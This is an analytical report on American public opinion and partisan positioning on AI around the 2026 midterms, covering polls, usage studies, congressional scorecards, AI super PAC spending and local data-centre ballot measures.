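According to Buchanan, who heads the polling firm Cygnal, 1% of its respondents cited AI to explain their votes in the November 2026 elections, making it "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Earlier polls make this believable. In January the cost of living topped Politico's list of concerns, named by 50% of adults, and data centres ranked low.

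Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance in March, but found it was rising faster than any other. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, accuses the firm of using leading questions to test Democratic messages. That is a reason to distrust the firm's findings on which messages win votes, but it matters less for the ranking, which came from asking people to choose between issues.

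However, people can strongly dislike something they consider a low priority. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. On election day, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents were strongly opposed in March, and people who lack an opinion do not usually choose the strongest answer.

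The 1% figure also depends on what the question measures. If everybody ranked AI fifth among their reasons for voting, a question about the main reason would record 0%. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may answer "cost of living". AI can hardly decide a vote between candidates who hold the same position on it or never mention it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event where Buchanan spoke that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing AI had done.

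This reading is more convincing for data centres than for AI policy in general, where people seem less ready to act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it when given a link at the end of the survey.

### Does using AI settle opinion?

Using AI every day might make people's opinions of it firmer, since they can judge it for themselves. It might also divide the parties if one side's supporters used AI and the other's avoided it. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) examined the second possibility using Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in spring 2024.

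Most of this gap reflects education and jobs. Among the workers surveyed, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely to be frequent users, but only 0.8 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for education and other personal characteristics. When they also adjusted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to be frequent users. Republicans and Democrats in similar jobs probably use AI about equally, so using it has not become a sign of party loyalty.

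Democratic and Republican workers were also about equally likely to expect technology or AI to eliminate their job within five years (14.1% and 13.1%, respectively). Annenberg's spring 2026 survey found an 18-point gap, but it asked whether people were *worried* about losing a job or some hours. Democrats may be more likely to worry about a risk that both parties rate similarly.

The best experiment on whether using AI changes people's opinions of it is old. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, the people encouraged to use it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely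 to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change.

If half an hour with a chatbot can change people's opinions of AI, those opinions were not very firm in 2023. But the researchers measured the change in the same sitting, so it may not have lasted. Frequent use of AI at work more than doubled in the United States between spring 2024 and the end of 2025, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited stayed at about half. Either using AI changes opinions only briefly, or bad news about AI cancelled out the effect.

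Two small studies that followed users over time found their opinions shifting rather than simply settling. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported growing more dependent on AI over more than a year, while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed users three times, found that more of them came to accept AI at work as "not cheating" even as they trusted the safety of their data less. Neither study compared the parties.

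### What a panel study would need to show

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show how many of them change their minds about AI, which ordinary polls cannot. Suppose 54 of 100 Republicans say in spring that AI is moving too fast, and 54 say so again in autumn. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 20 people dropped the view and 20 others adopted it, in which case 40% of the group switched.

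Some of the data already exist. Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both of its 2026 surveys, and about 70% of the workers in Bloom and Makridis's sample answered more than once. But Bloom and Makridis tracked use of AI, not whether opinions about it were stable. Pollsters also change their questions too often. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) found that only two of nine AI topics appeared in at least three of four Pew surveys from 2021 to 2024.

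A survey would need to ask the same people identically worded questions at least three times to help separate real change from careless answering. If people are only answering carelessly, their first answers should match their third about as well as their second, whereas if their opinions are drifting, the match should get worse with time. Each round would also need to ask how certain people are and how much the issue matters to them, and let them answer "don't know".

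If opinions are hardening, fewer people should switch sides in each round of interviews, and those who do should move towards their own party's position. The interviews would have to start before party leaders settle on opposite sides. Researchers could then give randomly chosen groups an opposing argument or a real politician's position, and check months later whether any effect remained. One randomised experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. It asked people to reflect on parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then to divide $100 among organisations that deal with AI's consequences. The results could show which loyalties shape opinions on AI, but not how long those opinions last.

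Opinion can also look calmer than it is when people drop out of a panel. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes yearly interviews about AI in museums, in which the number of participants fell from 23 to 19. One of those who left was among the strongest critics, so the remaining group may have seemed more accepting than the original one. Yearly interviews may also make participants think about AI more than other people do. A national panel would need a fresh sample in each round to measure that difference.

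## How political parties are taking sides on AI

The last test of a hardened debate is whether party leaders have taken fixed and opposite sides. In 2024 they had not done so on AI. That year the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House of Representatives appointed a task force with 12 members from each party, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. By mid-2026, among members of Congress who spoke about AI, most Republicans were praising it and most Democrats were criticising it. But the parties were much further apart on data centres than on safety, and each had dissenters.

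### The Trump administration and its Republican critics

President Trump began his second term opposed to strict regulation of AI, and his allies in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating it. In 2025 House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local AI rules for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, count two failed attempts by Republican leaders to force such a block through Congress. Trump then signed an order telling David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so the objections came from the right as well as the left.

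During 2026 the administration accepted some oversight of AI. Trump issued an order on AI oversight around June, and in late September the heads of leading companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These steps are modest, but they make it hard to describe the president as simply opposed to rules.

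He has been more consistent about data centres. In August he wrote that communities would refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

Many Republicans in Congress agree with his general approach. Tom McClintock of California said of AI that "the less government is involved in this, the better", and Andy Barr of Kentucky called it "a China issue". But Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked the industry forcefully, and Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, grew more sceptical of data centres as his election approached. Even Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom Democrats attacked as a friend of the industry, sponsored an unsuccessful bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) had described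 a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI law Congress could plausibly pass before the elections.

### Democrats who dislike the label "anti-AI"

The most ambitious proposals come from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, sponsored the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Yet Sanders has said that AI is not inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it.

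Other Democrats have become critical of AI recently. In February, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Democratic governors who had championed AI were "in fast retreat". Mills reports that Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, like Abbott in Texas, became more doubtful about data centres before the election. Leaders of both parties seem to have been following voters, the reverse of what the theory of elite cues describes.

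Democrats showed their unease when a reporter tried to classify their views on AI. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Anusha Mathur collected statements and bills, labelled members as positive, critical or mixed, and emailed them to ask if they agreed. Anxious Democratic press officers called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen members to another category. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" but now also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive, not mixed. Democrats' reasons to hedge included fear of falling behind China and the large sums the industry was spending on the elections.

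### Two counts of Congress

Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view from most of their party colleagues. NOTUS concludes that views in Congress now largely follow party lines.

Newsweek reached a different conclusion in a larger study. Its AI Policy Scorecard uses votes, sponsored bills and public statements to rate 537 members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, *Media Monitor* (2026) gives averages of 4.4 for Republicans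 and 3.9 for Democrats, so both parties lean towards the boosters when the subject is competition with China.

The two counts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. NOTUS gave each member a single label, and support for building AI infrastructure, such as Utah Senator Mike Lee's argument for easier permits, could count as "positive". This method can make a disagreement about data centres look like a disagreement about AI. The NOTUS count also covers only about half of Congress, and members who speak up about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't.

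Newsweek's scores are built partly from general statements, so members can score well by saying that they favour sensible rules. Two parties can therefore have similar averages on regulation while disagreeing about every bill that reaches the floor. Republicans told NOTUS that Democrats wanted "a heavier hand". The parties seem to have clearly opposed positions on data centres and a real but less settled disagreement about how much to regulate AI companies.

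### Spending by AI political committees

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so voters could not tell from the spending which side each party was on.

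Curi (2026) points out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' commercials largely avoided AI. A viewer could have watched dozens of them without learning that AI companies were involved.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it went to party primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future, which represents industry opponents of regulation, tried to defeat Bores, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned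 on AI safety.

After that contest the committees became cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

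Win rates can mislead because a committee can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The main cryptocurrency network, which was the model for the AI ones, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation also needs care, because most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, including those on Public First's own side.

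### Why the Democratic wave hides AI's effect

Democrats won control of Congress in November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes their wins in key races partly to opposition to data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline" and took Graham's seat. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and won. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, far more than the AI committees spent in total.

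But Democrats also won where hardly anyone was arguing about AI. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not added a member in any chamber, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). A swing that broad would have removed many Republicans whatever their views on data centres. Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living were on voters' minds everywhere, and in one post-election poll only 1% of respondents gave AI as a reason for their vote.

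Newsweek argues that the Republicans keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election had scores that marked them as AI boosters. So did two of the five senators, which is 40%, though the magazine reports 60%. The House figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who defended similar seats and won. If four-fifths of all Republicans in close races were boosters, for example, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote, only one fewer than the actual count.

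Individual races are also hard to interpret. In Ohio, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, and Elon Musk's political committee also helped Husted, so data centres were not the only powerful interest involved. Brown accused Husted of giving $2.5 billion to outside companies and billionaires, which is a complaint about favouritism as much as about AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption" and that data centres fitted both themes.

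A better test would compare Republican AI boosters with Republican AI sceptics in districts that had voted alike two years earlier. If the boosters lost more support, AI would be part of the reason.

### The local votes on data centres

The ballot measures give clearer evidence because people voted directly on data centres, with no candidate's name or party beside the question. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November.

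| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, often only on large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Other limits or statements of opposition | 7 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other steps towards construction | 6 | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

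Harwood was the exception, because the review would have restricted data centres. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local contests earlier in the year. Three more contests were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

These places are not representative of the country, because Ohio alone had 21 of the measures and a question usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed something and residents have organised against it. Still, opposition in Ohio extends beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

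Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said after the election that Democrats and Republicans voted in much the same way in places that restricted data centres. Confirming this would require precinct results. But a 40-to-1 record across ten states, including Kansas and Ohio as well as California and Illinois, would be hard to achieve if Republicans had voted heavily the other way. The parties' representatives in Congress are therefore more divided over data centres than their voters are.

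### Had voters already sorted themselves by party?

The strongest academic claim of a partisan split over AI comes from Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), who write in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that beliefs about AI's economic effects are already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". The paper appeared in June 2026, but its survey dates from November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

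The researchers showed people a short video about ChatGPT, asked them about AI's economic effects, and sorted them into four groups by their answers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only companies. Another 33.5% expected it to make workers better at their jobs. The rest expected little change or said they did not know.

Americans in the first group, who saw AI as a threat, were more likely than those in the second to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Joe Biden. Politicians showed the opposite pattern in 2026, with Republicans championing AI and Democrats criticising it. Canadians who saw AI as a threat, unlike their American counterparts, leaned towards the New Democrats, a left-wing party with ties to trade unions.

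The American result fits the polls, in which Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023 but no longer were in 2025. If opinion had settled along party lines in 2023, it should not have moved so easily. Republican voters may have followed Trump towards AI. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

The paper also gives good evidence of agreement. Participants could choose up to three of ten policies for dealing with technological change, and regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular across the groups. People who saw AI as a threat supported regulating AI, taxing it and cutting immigration more than optimists did. A politician could build opposing programmes from these differences, as Borwein and colleagues argue, but the groups differ in degree on whether there should be oversight at all. This is consistent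 with polls that find majorities in both parties for more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that participants preferred public regulation to letting companies regulate themselves.

### Could data centres turn AI risk into a party issue?

A person can oppose a local data centre because of the noise and the electricity bill without considering whether AI might escape human control. A senator could welcome data centres but insist on strict tests for the systems that run in them. The Trump administration's policy in late 2026 is a weak version of the senator's position, combining enthusiastic support for construction with voluntary audits of AI companies.

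Politicians and campaigners do not always separate AI safety from opposition to data centres. Curi's list of candidates who might strengthen "the AI safety movement" in Congress includes both Scott Wiener of California, known for legislation on transparency about advanced AI, and Matt Little of Minnesota, who wants a national ban on building data centres. A Republican who regards data centres as a source of jobs and a means of beating China could easily see a movement that includes both men as a Democratic campaign against the industry. Opinion on fracking similarly divided early because people could fit it into an older argument about energy.

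Some of the advertising in 2026 pushed toward a partisan divide on AI. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans over their records on AI in four states. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, ran advertisements against both Republicans and Democrats, an approach less likely to divide the parties.

So far, concern about the danger itself has not become identified with either party. Newsweek's safety scores were close, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in a March NBC poll did not trust either party to handle AI adequately. On 19 November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The count is rough, because Anthropic's model Claude did the first grading and Amram checked nearly all the senators but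 fewer of the House members. Politicians also risk much less by making a statement than by casting a vote.

Data centres could bring the parties closer together or divide them further. If Republican voters keep opposing data centres in their areas, more Republican politicians may do what Abbott did, and the widest gap in Congress would begin to narrow. But Democrats may conclude from the November results that attacking data centres wins elections, and Republicans may defend them more strongly in response. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo has warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, since some regions want the investment.

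With control of Congress, Democrats can bring their own AI bills to the floor from January 2027, though Trump can veto them. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a reform group that works with both parties, wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them. If Democrats passed a law creating one and Trump vetoed it as an attack on American industry, voters would get the clear, opposing cues on safety that they have mostly lacked. Amram thinks Trump might sign it instead, because he has never been firmly committed to particular AI policies. Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two Democrats who competed to lead the new Senate majority, are both on Amram's list. Van Hollen, the challenger, has said that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today".
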